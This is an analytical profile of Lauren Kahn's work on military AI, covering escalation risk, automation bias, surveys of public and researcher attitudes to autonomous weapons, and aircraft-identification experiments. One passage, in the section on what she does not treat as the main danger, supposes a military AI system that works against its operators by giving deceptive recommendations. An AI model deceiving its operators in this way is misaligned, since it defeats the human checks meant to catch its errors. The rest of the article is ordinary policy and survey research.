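# Lauren Kahn on attitudes to military AI and US-China confidence-building measures

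## Lauren Kahn's career and her account of the risk from military AI

Lauren Kahn studies how armed forces use artificial intelligence. She is a senior research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. With the political scientist Michael Horowitz and other co-authors, she has surveyed what people think of military AI (any AI-enabled system built for or used by armed forces, from logistics software to weapons) and tested how they behave when such a system advises them. Since 2020 she has also argued for agreements between rivals, including the United States and China, that would keep an accident with one of these systems from growing into a war.

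Kahn holds two degrees from the University of Pennsylvania, one in international relations and one in computer and information technology. She began at Perry World House, the university's global policy institute, where she helped launch a project on emerging technologies. *CFR to Welcome New Fellows on China, India, and Defense Policy* announced that she would join the Council on Foreign Relations on August 2, apparently in 2021, and she was still there in June 2023. She then moved to CSET, and from there took an assignment at the Pentagon, in the office for force development and emerging capabilities, according to CSET's *Lauren Kahn*. Horowitz, the office's first head, took charge in July 2023 and had a large part in revising the department's directive on autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapons policymaker departs for academia*. Perry World House (2024)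 announced his return to Penn that August. Kahn's biographies give no dates for her assignment, so it is unclear whether the two overlapped, but she had left by May 2026. The web journal LLRX credits her with work there on national and international policies and norms for AI and autonomy, the kind of policy she writes about.

### The terms

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. According to *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* in Communications of the ACM, the Ukrainian company Saker claimed to have fielded one, a drone called the Saker Scout, and to have carried out small-scale autonomous attacks with it. A decision-support system gives a person a recommendation to accept or reject. In *Mending the “Broken Arrow”*, Kahn (2022) imagines software that suggests to a commander in a crisis how to change the posture of the forces. Militaries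 already use systems of this broad type in war, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) mentions American use of them against Iran. Human judgment has to come before the drone is launched, whereas a commander using decision support exercises judgment after the system has made its recommendation, and the outcome depends on how the commander interprets it.

A human in the loop is a person who must approve an action before a system takes it. Most of Kahn's policy writing is about preventing inadvertent escalation, in which an accident or misreading makes a crisis or war worse without either side intending it.

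### How an accident could escalate

Her 2022 article is about nuclear forces, but the reasoning also applies to conventional ones. It starts with a system error, which may arise because the training data is inadequate or biased, or because engineers have added complex new functions that do not work well with an old command system. Plenty of civilian software fails in the same ways, usually with little harm as long as somebody notices.

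The person monitoring a military AI system may not notice its errors, because people tend to rely on automated systems more than the systems' accuracy warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) stress in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that people do this, a tendency known as automation bias, even when other information contradicts the system. Militaries want AI largely because it handles data faster than people can, but the faster it works, the more the human check looks like a bottleneck, which gives commanders a reason to shorten or drop it. Kahn also warns of "cascades", in which a small fault in one part of a complex system sets off larger ones while the operators lose control.

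The remaining danger is that the other side retaliates for a software error, starting a fight that neither government chose. If a patrol drone strays over a border and fires, the rival government has to decide whether anyone ordered the attack. The drone's owners may say that nobody did, but if they understand their own system poorly, a possibility that Kahn raises, they will struggle to explain what happened, let alone prove it. *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (Kahn, 2023) adds that states have no established protocol for such a case.

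People can intervene at each of these steps. Testing reduces errors, and training helps users catch them. For the errors that get through, Kahn wants confidence-building measures, such as notifications or hotlines, which reduce misperception between rivals without limiting their arsenals.

### Petrov's false alarm

Kahn's example is from autumn 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet early-warning bunker. In Imbrie and Buchanan's account in *Hitting the Books*, sirens blared and a screen flashed the word "launch". Petrov, unsure whether the alarm was real, did not respond at once. The system reported two more missiles, then another two, and rated the attack at its highest level of confidence. Petrov correctly reported the warning to his superiors as an error.

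The system gave its false alarm the highest confidence rating, so the rating could not help the user recognize the error. He stopped the error from going further because he did not believe the system and because procedure left him a little time between the alarm and any retaliation. As a result, the United States never had to interpret a Soviet response. Had Soviet forces started preparing to fire, American officers would have seen real preparations without knowing of anything on their own side that explained them.

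Kahn worries that AI will leave nobody to question a false alarm as Petrov did. A government might remove the officer to save time, or it might keep an officer who trusts the machine. A rule that requires a human in the loop prevents only the removal. Better technology does not clearly solve the problem of trust either. Kahn accepts that AI could greatly improve early warning, but an officer whose system has never raised a false alarm has less reason than Petrov had to doubt an alarm. Petrov's case is a single one that ended well, with machinery much simpler than today's. The case shows that a sceptical operator can stop a disaster, but not how many operators would be sceptical. Finding that out takes experiments, which Kahn and her co-authors later ran.

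### What she does not treat as the main danger

In 2022 Kahn wanted the nuclear powers to declare that a human would always confirm a launch. She thought they would give up nothing by doing so, because none of them had given the decision to a machine. Even the Soviet "dead hand" system, which came closest, passed the authority to junior officers if contact with the leadership broke off. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn 2025) seems like a retreat from this position. In it she writes that the phrase "human-in-the-loop" creates a false sense of security, and that a human in control can even make things worse. For example, when an F/A-18 fighter is launched by catapult from an aircraft carrier, the Navy tells the pilot to keep both hands off the stick, because the flight computer sets the angle better and manual correction makes a crash more likely.

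The two positions are consistent if the value of a human check depends on the task. A nuclear launch is irreversible, so a check is worth the delay. On the catapult, the computer is better at the job and a check only adds errors. US policy similarly calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can mean a great deal of supervision or very little.

In the same essay she argues that even the most autonomous military AI systems mostly work in teams with people, and that the most important dangers come from friction within those teams. She calls it a myth that the main risks lie in the technology itself or in ever more autonomy, and she sets aside artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or exceed human cognition, as speculative. She is fairly hopeful about this friction, because an army can test its equipment and make its users train in a way that a software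 company cannot.

This argument is persuasive for a system that does roughly what its designers intended but sometimes makes mistakes. It is less persuasive for a system that works against its operators, because training users to spot mistaken recommendations does not necessarily prepare them to spot deceptive ones. How much this matters depends on how capable AI becomes and how soon, which Kahn and Horowitz discussed in two articles in 2025.

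### The two articles of 2025

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, written for the publication AI Frontiers, answer people such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who have held up the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for governing AI. They think that the comparison fails on three counts:

- AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in every sector. The atom's most important geopolitical use is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.
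- AI has no input that a few states can withhold from everyone else. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, but smugglers have moved those into China, better algorithms can partly replace them, and anyone can copy a trained model.
- The strategic value of AI rises by degrees. Even an old and crude nuclear weapon changes a country's standing at once, whereas an old and crude AI model does not.

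They describe the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which needs something to withhold. For AI, they would rather strengthen bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization that set standards for widely available technology.

One reader, who claimed to have worked on the non-proliferation agreements of the 1970s and 1980s, objected below the article that control of nuclear materials had failed long ago, since nine countries now have the bomb. That weakens the contrast with AI a little, but nine countries in eighty years is still slow compared with the spread of AI models, and Horowitz and Kahn have the stronger argument here. Their claim about degrees is weaker. They concede that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, and AI would then resemble the bomb in the respect that matters most.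 Their argument therefore holds only if superintelligence is distant or impossible.

They make that case in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, September 2025; since reposted online by Eric Vandenbroeck). They argue that researchers cannot agree on what AGI is, so a government racing to build it has no clear goal. The leading models still had many of the weaknesses of 2022, including shallow reasoning and poor long-term memory, and OpenAI's GPT-5 looked to them like an ordinary improvement. Even a transformative invention takes a long time to spread. Nikolaus Otto built his combustion engine in 1876, but cars became common only decades later, and the most prominent early leader was Ford, an American company that had found a better way of manufacturing them. They say China has understood this and aims for widespread adoption of AI across its industries by 2027. They write that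 "racing toward a myth is not sound policy", a line quoted in Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025), and want Washington to train its officials and fix its data systems instead.

People who expect superintelligence soon think the history of engines and electricity is a poor guide to AI, because an AI system that could improve itself, unlike an engine, might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes AGI as the equivalent of millions of brilliant minds working tirelessly at machine speed, says it may arrive soon, and concludes that the United States has no time to spare. On this view, the vagueness of the term AGI matters little if a country can build it without agreeing on what counts as AGI. Horowitz and Kahn accept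 that officials should keep thinking about AGI and that some of the policies they favour would bring it closer, but they disagree with this camp about which possibility should set priorities.

Progress in 2026 has weakened some of the article's premises. Its list of AI's weaknesses is the most outdated part, because the strongest models now prove new mathematics and work through long tasks as agents, and "shallow reasoning" no longer describes them. This removes one of the main reasons the article gave for thinking superintelligence was not close, though it does not establish that it is. The slow timetable for adoption also looks somewhat less plausible. In DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), the Pentagon reports that over 1.3 million of its personnel used its generative AI platform in five months, although a count of users is weak evidence of whether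 they work any better.

The claim that AI is hard to restrict has held up well. In July 2026 the newsletter Faster, Please! rated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, about level with Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before. Kimi K3 was soon to be free to download. The best American models still led on broader measures, but a lead that short would give an export cartel little to withhold. Whether the lead is too short to matter depends, again, on what a few months of superintelligence would be worth.

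### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disagreed over limits on the models' military use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow unrestricted use, saying the company "cannot in good conscience accede" (Fortune, 2026). Kahn commented on the dispute in a CNBC article on the day of the Pentagon's deadline (CSET, *Anthropic faces lose-lose scenario in Pentagon conflict*, 2026). The Pentagon then moved to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for AI on its classified networks. By September, it had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

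Kahn welcomed the May agreements, telling DefenseScoop that they were "long overdue" and "frankly, inevitable". She had mundane benefits in mind, since the Pentagon is "a world of paper" and AI could take over much of the form-filling and formatting. She credited Anthropic, the first company on the classified side, with opening the way. She also approved of the department's promise of "lawful operational use", which she thought answered some of the anxiety about frontier AI. The promise does not settle whether a supplier may set limits stricter than the law's, and she did not address that question in the comments DefenseScoop printed.

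She cautioned that the agreements would have no real effect at scale unless the Pentagon next trained users to guard against automation bias and taught them what these systems do badly. She expected the choice of several models to help, because users who get different answers to the same question from two models learn that the systems don't all work the same way.

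## Surveys of support for autonomous weapons and other military AI

Anthropic's refusal in 2026 is an example of people outside the armed forces limiting military use of AI. Voters, public officials and the researchers who build AI systems could also set limits, and Kahn has co-written studies of all three groups, using surveys from 2018 to 2020.

A survey can measure whether people approve of a technology, how much they worry about its safety, or whether they would work on it. A change in one of these attitudes does not always bring the expected change in another. Between 2018 and 2020, Americans became very slightly less worried about the safety of autonomous systems, but their support for most of those systems fell.

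### Approval among the public and local officials

In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) questioned 1,000 American adults in autumn 2018 and 1,000 in autumn 2020, as part of a large academic election survey. They asked respondents to imagine that advances in technology had made four kinds of autonomous system possible, including weapons that could target and fire with "no input from humans after activation". Respondents rated their support on a scale from 1 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support), with a midpoint of 2.5.

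| Autonomous system | Mean support, 2018 | Mean support, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber defense | 2.57 | 2.36 |
| Surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 |
| Vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 |
| Weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 |

Autonomous weapons had the least support in both years, and that support fell by 0.17 points. Support for cyber defense fell by slightly more, so the decline was not specific to lethal uses. It may not have been specific to the military either, since support for surgery also fell. Horowitz and colleagues know of no technical change in those two years that the public would have noticed. With only two waves, the second during a pandemic, it is hard to tell a trend from an unusual year.

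People's main safety concern about autonomous weapons was harm to civilians, and that hardly changed. But they were more willing to support the weapons for "a military mission of high importance to US national security" (2.31 in 2020) than to support their development in general (2.03). By contrast, people approved of autonomous cars and surgery more than they wanted to use them themselves. One plausible reason is that passengers and patients bear the risk themselves, while the risk from a weapon on a vital mission falls mostly on others.

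In *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) studied 690 American local officials surveyed by the polling project CivicPulse in October 2020. Besides answering questions about vehicles and surgery, the officials rated nine other uses of AI from "very unsupportive" to "very supportive". Supporters of AI for "surveillance and monitoring of military targets" outnumbered opponents by 38 percentage points, while opponents of AI for the "use of military force" outnumbered supporters by 12 points.

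The second item could cover decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons, so the result does not measure opposition to the weapons alone. It is also less negative than some of the results for civilian uses. Opponents led by 32 points on using AI in prison sentencing and by 25 on using it to hire and promote local officials. The officials surveyed were apparently more bothered by AI choosing their colleagues than by AI in war, which suggests that much of their unease is about machines judging people in general.

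### Familiarity with AI

In the 2020 survey of the public, Horowitz and colleagues scored each person's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5. People got one point each for using AI at home, using it at work and letting it choose their music or films, and up to two more for correct answers to a short quiz. Moving from low to high familiarity was associated with 9% more support for autonomous vehicles, 10% more for surgery and 6% more for cyber defense, but familiarity was unrelated to support for autonomous weapons. Similarly, the local officials who used AI were more supportive of using it in military surveillance, but not in the use of force.

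*Adopting AI* argues that familiarity affects attitudes through experience. People who use AI every day learn roughly what it does well, and they can imagine encountering it in a car or a hospital. They know autonomous weapons from *The Terminator* and from campaigns against "killer robots", so the weapons feel familiar although hardly anyone has used one. People also worry about harm to civilians and are reluctant to let a machine decide whom to kill.

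Inexperience cannot be the whole explanation, because hardly anyone has operated an autonomous cyber defense either, and familiarity was associated with support for that. The fear of civilian deaths probably matters more. In the regression table for weapons, people who used AI at home or work were slightly more supportive, though this result was only weakly significant, while people who did well on the quiz were clearly less supportive. (The article's text describes the first result as stronger than the table does, and reports no link between the quiz and greater support for any of the four systems.) If the table is right, these opposite tendencies cancel out in the combined score, and knowing more about AI makes people warier of arming it. But the quiz is weak evidence for that, because it had only two questions. One was which of four statistical methods is not a form of supervised learning,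 and many people must have guessed.

The study's other main idea, about delegation, has a similar problem. People who used ride-hailing apps before the pandemic were much keener on self-driving cars, supposedly because they were used to letting someone else drive. But they were also more supportive of autonomous weapons, which have nothing to do with being a passenger. Perhaps using Uber in 2019 was partly a sign of being open to new technology.

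In both surveys, Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of autonomous weapons and, among the officials, of AI in the use of force. Officials who worried about biased algorithms, or who put privacy above gathering information, were less supportive. Among the public, military service made no clear difference to support.

The US Air Force's research office helped to pay for both studies, according to the funding statements in Horowitz and colleagues and in Horowitz and Kahn. The Minerva Research Initiative, the Pentagon's social science programme, also supported the first. There is little sign that this funding skewed the results in the funders' favour, since weapons received the least support.

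### Researchers' willingness to work on military AI

Public approval is of limited use to an army if the people who can build the systems refuse to build them. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, including Kahn and Horowitz, surveyed machine-learning researchers for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In September and October 2019, they emailed 3,030 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey.

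Each respondent saw two of three military uses and said whether they would support or oppose researchers in their country working on them, on a scale from −2 to 2. Average support was −1.3 for lethal autonomous weapons, −0.3 for surveillance for intelligence agencies and +0.5 for military logistics. The share who strongly opposed the work was 58% for weapons, 20% for surveillance and 6% for logistics. Most of these researchers therefore did not object to all military work.

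After asking about other researchers, Zhang and colleagues asked opponents what they would do if their own organisation took on such a project. Among opponents of work on autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid the project, and 42% (31% of all respondents) said they would resign or threaten to.

Researchers have sometimes acted on such views, although threatening to resign in a survey commits them to nothing. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon computer-vision project, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In the survey, 59% of respondents supported that decision and 9% opposed it. The protest did not permanently keep Google out of military work, since the company was part of the Pentagon's agreements of May 2026.

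The researchers also trusted the military much less than the public did. On a scale from 0 to 3, those working in the United States rated their trust in the US military to shape AI in the public interest at 0.73. The American public rated theirs at 1.56 in a 2018 survey with a similar question. The researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did, with scores of 1.74 and 1.06 respectively. The researchers' distrust of the military is a practical problem for the Pentagon, which needs their help.

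The sample has limits. The researchers who replied were more likely to be academics than those who did not, and had somewhat weaker publication records. Of those who replied, 91% were men. They answered three years before ChatGPT, when far fewer of them worked on anything armies would want to buy. The funders included the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, Open Philanthropy and Minerva. In a short version of the article, Zhang and colleagues also thank CSET, Kahn's later employer, for research support.

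The officials and the researchers are both elites of a kind, but neither survey was designed to reach the generals who would advise on fielding an autonomous weapon or the diplomats who would negotiate limits on one. Kahn's later work with West Point cadets comes closer to the military, although cadets are decades away from such decisions.

### Does opposition depend on the scenario?

The polls matter in law as well as in politics. The Martens Clause, in the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits means of warfare that go against the "dictates of public conscience". Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons therefore cite polls as evidence of public conscience. According to *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an article in *Security Studies*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that about 55% of American adults opposed the weapons. Ipsos polls for Human Rights Watch, which supports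 a ban, found about 61% opposition across several countries.

The meaning of these majorities depends on why people object. People who expect a machine to hit the wrong people might change their minds if it gets more accurate, but those who think a machine should never decide to kill will not. Answers to a simple for-or-against question don't distinguish between these two groups, and the opposition also includes people who dislike weapons of every kind.

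In a 2016 experiment, Horowitz varied the scenario and found that opposition to autonomous weapons fell substantially when they would be more useful militarily than the alternatives. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, he explained that if people had still refused a weapon that worked better or protected American troops, that would have been strong evidence of a firm objection, but they did not. A reply on the same blog, *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), apparently by Carpenter, accused him of loading the question by telling people about the weapons' advantages without asking supporters to consider the drawbacks.

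This is a good objection to using Horowitz's experiment to estimate how many people support autonomous weapons. But it does not support the view that opposition is fixed, because it assumes that hearing about drawbacks would also change people's answers. Horowitz strongly suspected that it would. The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to about whether answers depend on the scenario.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* reports a later experiment that handled the problem better. Its 999 American participants read about a commander on a UN-mandated mission against insurgents, who could send either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. Since both drones would kill, a general dislike of war gave people no reason to prefer either. Participants were at first substantially averse to the autonomous drone, but support for it rose quickly when they learned that it was even slightly less likely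 to misidentify its target. Telling them that officers would be responsible for any civilian deaths had no such effect, and there was only limited evidence that concern for human dignity drove opposition.

In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran tests in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China to see whether only Americans reacted this way, and whether people relaxed their principles because the targets were insurgents or terrorists. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was higher overall in China.

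Horowitz's side has the stronger argument. Much of the opposition depends on how people expect the weapons to perform, and it can weaken a lot when that expectation changes. But average support could shift even if a sizeable minority would oppose the weapons in any scenario, and these experiments do not show how large that minority is. The participants also had to take the error rates as given. In a real war, the army would announce that its drone makes fewer mistakes, and people would have to decide whether to believe it. If they care about errors, a single well-publicised accident could greatly reduce support.

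### Opinion in 2026

The three studies Kahn co-wrote are now a record of opinion before most people had used a chatbot. The most useful recent evidence comes from Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, for whom Ipsos surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries between January 28 and March 2, 2026. The Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation funded the survey. (Horowitz and Kahn's own nine-country study, on identifying aircraft, tested behaviour rather than approval.)

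Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The table gives the averages for three of them: analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes, identifying possible targets for air strikes, and a defense system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

| Country | Satellite analysis | Air-strike targets | Autonomous defense system |
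|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but support for it fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain. People were fairly comfortable with the other five, including target selection for air strikes, despite the risk of automation bias. Small differences between countries mean little, because respondents in each may use the scale differently.

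Jungherr and colleagues also asked about the moral principle directly, and Americans gave an average of 6.05 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. Yet they gave the autonomous defense system 4.31, so many must have endorsed the rule and then accepted an apparent exception to it. The same pattern appears in the other countries. Some respondents may hold the principle loosely. Others may have thought it did not apply, because the system was defensive and the phrase "enemy units" does not necessarily suggest people. An attacking weapon in a city would probably have scored lower.

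People whose principled opposition was one standard deviation stronger rated the autonomous system 0.17 points lower, but across all six uses the difference was practically zero. Belief that AI benefits society made a much larger difference, adding 0.63 points across the six uses and 0.74 for the autonomous system. Hawkish views on military force had the second-largest effect across the six uses. People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may think their country needs a dangerous technology that its rivals will have.

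General attitudes to AI can matter even though the 2020 finding was that familiarity with AI did not increase support for autonomous weapons, because using AI is different from thinking well of it. Machine-learning researchers, who know AI best, were among the most opposed to its use in weapons.

Americans' average answer on autonomous weapons was below the midpoint in 2020 and above it in 2026, but the wording changed too much to conclude that they have become more supportive of these weapons. Respondents in 2020 rated their support for developing weapons that target and fire by themselves, while those in 2026 judged a defensive system on a battlefield. The experiments suggest that this change alone could account for much of the difference.

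The 2026 averages probably also make the public look somewhat more favourable than it is. They leave out people who said they could not assess any of the six uses, a group that ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People with strong principled objections to autonomous killing were more likely to be in this group. The survey also closed too early to capture much of the reaction to reports of AI-assisted targeting in the American strikes on Iran, which may have been the first real example many people had heard of.

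## Experiments on how people use AI advice in a military task

People who approve of AI choosing targets for air strikes may still distrust its choices in practice, or may accept them all without checking them. Kahn and her co-authors studied what people do by giving them a simple military task and an adviser that was often wrong. Members of the public in nine countries took part in 2022, and cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025.

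### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as when a radar operator fires at a friendly plane that the computer has labelled hostile. An error of omission is a failure to act because the system gave no warning, such as when the operator ignores an enemy plane that the computer has missed.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which a person rejects an algorithm's advice even when it is reliable. Not all research on civilians finds this aversion. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment.

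Calibrated trust lies between the two and matches the system's accuracy. Someone with calibrated trust will still follow wrong advice occasionally, because it makes sense to rely on a system that is right 95% of the time if they can't check its advice. Whether a single mistake shows bias therefore depends on how often the system is right and what else the person knew.

### The USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. In their West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of harmful distrust. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. They are clearly right about the plane's movement, since Aegis showed it climbing while the crew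 reported that it was descending.

Aircraft send coded signals that help radar operators tell friend from foe. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Aegis detected the airliner's civilian signal soon after take-off, but an operator had also picked up a military signal from a plane on the ground at the same airport and wrongly matched it to the airliner. The officer in charge of air defense accepted the match because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both signals. He had a sailor check the flight schedule, but the sailor didn't find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the flight was late.

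The crew combined a true signal with a false one and misread the altitude, so they did not simply overrule a correct verdict. The CSET report by Kahn and colleagues describes this more carefully than the later paper. It says the crew did not seem to recognize what Aegis was showing them, and a note mentions display design and confirmation bias as other possible causes. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that leaked findings from the Navy's inquiry blamed the operators. But Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised to modify the displays as well as give operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The case is strong evidence that people with the final say can fail to use correct information, but weaker evidence of algorithm aversion, because the crew apparently never decided to distrust the machine.

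### The 2024 CSET report

In the same report, Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to the user, the design of the system and the organisation that runs it, with a case study for each.

Tesla's Autopilot is the case about users. In the first fatal American crash involving it, in 2016, the car failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver, who had ignored several alerts, was watching a film. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts, but drivers were not required to have training to use Autopilot. Regulators opened a new investigation four months later.

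On design, the report compares Airbus, whose computers stop pilots from exceeding safe limits, with Boeing, whose pilots can override the computer. Both approaches work well as long as the manufacturer applies its approach consistently and tells pilots about changes. Boeing did not properly explain new software on the 737 Max, and two crashes killed 346 people. On Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, ice disrupted the speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the plane amid so many warnings that they could hardly tell what was happening.

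The third case compares two air-defense systems that can fire without human input, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. The Army ran Patriot in automatic mode by default and trained its crews by rote, while the Navy had several sailors check each contact. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot twice misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In at least one of these incidents, a human in the loop confirmed the mistaken target.

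Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, explains both military cases differently. He accepts that people made mistakes, but argues that procurement officials and contractors made the central ones years earlier, while developing the software. He thinks a better organisational culture in the Army would not have prevented Patriot's malfunction, which he attributes to a disconnect between the soldiers who used the system and the contractors who wrote its software. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Ding explains why the computer was wrong and the CSET report explains why the crew believed it. But an army that adopted only the report's advice on training would still have had faulty software.

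That advice is to set standards for what users must understand, keep designs consistent through upgrades, and review an organisation's rules as its technology changes. It is sensible but general, and gives little guidance on how much training is enough. A handful of accidents, all chosen because something went wrong, also cannot show how often people trust a machine too much.

### The aircraft-identification task

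The experiments start with a lesson in telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. Each participant then goes through these steps:

1. Five practice rounds, with no time limit, a clear picture and immediate feedback.
2. Ten real rounds, five easier and five harder, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In the harder rounds one of the three features is completely hidden.
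3. In each real round, a first answer: friendly or enemy.
4. Advice from a teammate, which is either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst". The teammate has either "undergone extensive testing and training" or is "still undergoing testing".
5. A reminder of the first answer and a chance to change it.

The advice is randomly right or wrong. Combined with two kinds of adviser and two levels of testing, this makes eight conditions. In a ninth, the control, participants learn that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stands.

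The task is a simplified version of using a decision-support system, and comparing AI with human advice helps to separate trust in machines from willingness to take any advice. But the adviser described as well tested was wrong about half the time, as often as the other one. Participants could respond sensibly to the description, but they could not match their trust to the adviser's real accuracy because nobody told them what it was.

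### Nine countries and a curve

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the task to 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative, except that those in Russia and China covered only urban adults.

They expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They predicted that people with no background in AI would be wary of it, those with a little would rely on it too much, and those with a lot would get the balance about right. To test this, they scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it, and combined the scores into an index from 0 to 1. According to their model, people changed their answer after AI advice 20% of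 the time at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top.

In the model, a person's background *b* adds 1.289*b* − 1.547*b*² to the log-odds of switching. This amount rises to a peak at *b* = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, and then falls. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so the downward slope describes a small minority. The 16% also appears to be the prediction for a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. At 0.86, the highest score in the summary table, the formula gives about 19%, almost the same as for the lowest score. The simple averages also support a rise and fall, with the peak nearer the middle of the sample, but there is little evidence that experts rely on AI much less than beginners.

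The curve also measures how often people switched answers, which is not the same as bias, because someone who drops a wrong answer for a right one has used the system well. And if a switching rate of 20% among novices counts as aversion, it is odd to call a lower rate among experts balanced. A result in the appendix is better evidence that a background in AI helps. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than creating one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased.

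People's confidence in themselves also affected how often they switched their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. People were more willing to follow a human or AI adviser that had been extensively tested, though for AI the increase was only about 1.7 percentage points. They followed a well-tested human most often, but preferred the AI when the adviser was still in training.

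The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. People who cannot tell the planes apart have good reason to follow advice from a source that might be able to, so much of the switching was probably reasonable.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets in a compulsory international relations course. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 took part in return for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

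The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, and were more likely to find it exciting and to see many beneficial uses for it. But they were also more worried about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public clearly tended to agree.

To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

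| Measure | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516 trials) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Algorithm aversion | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
| Predicted automation bias when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice, a statistically significant difference. They also switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser (8.5%) as for one still in training (4.6%), while the young public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues had expected the cadets to be less averse to algorithms as well, but found no real difference.

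### What the percentages count

The predictions in the last row are about twice the rates in the first because they come from a model that includes only trials with wrong advice. The first row seems to also include trials with correct advice, where this error was impossible. Each person had five easy rounds, with a 4 in 9 chance of AI advice in each. That gives about 524 trials with AI advice for the 236 cadets and 1,560 for the 702 members of the public, close to the table's totals. If the advice was wrong in half of these trials, the error rates were 7.8% for cadets (20 out of 258) and 18.0% for the public (143 out of 796), close to the model's predictions.

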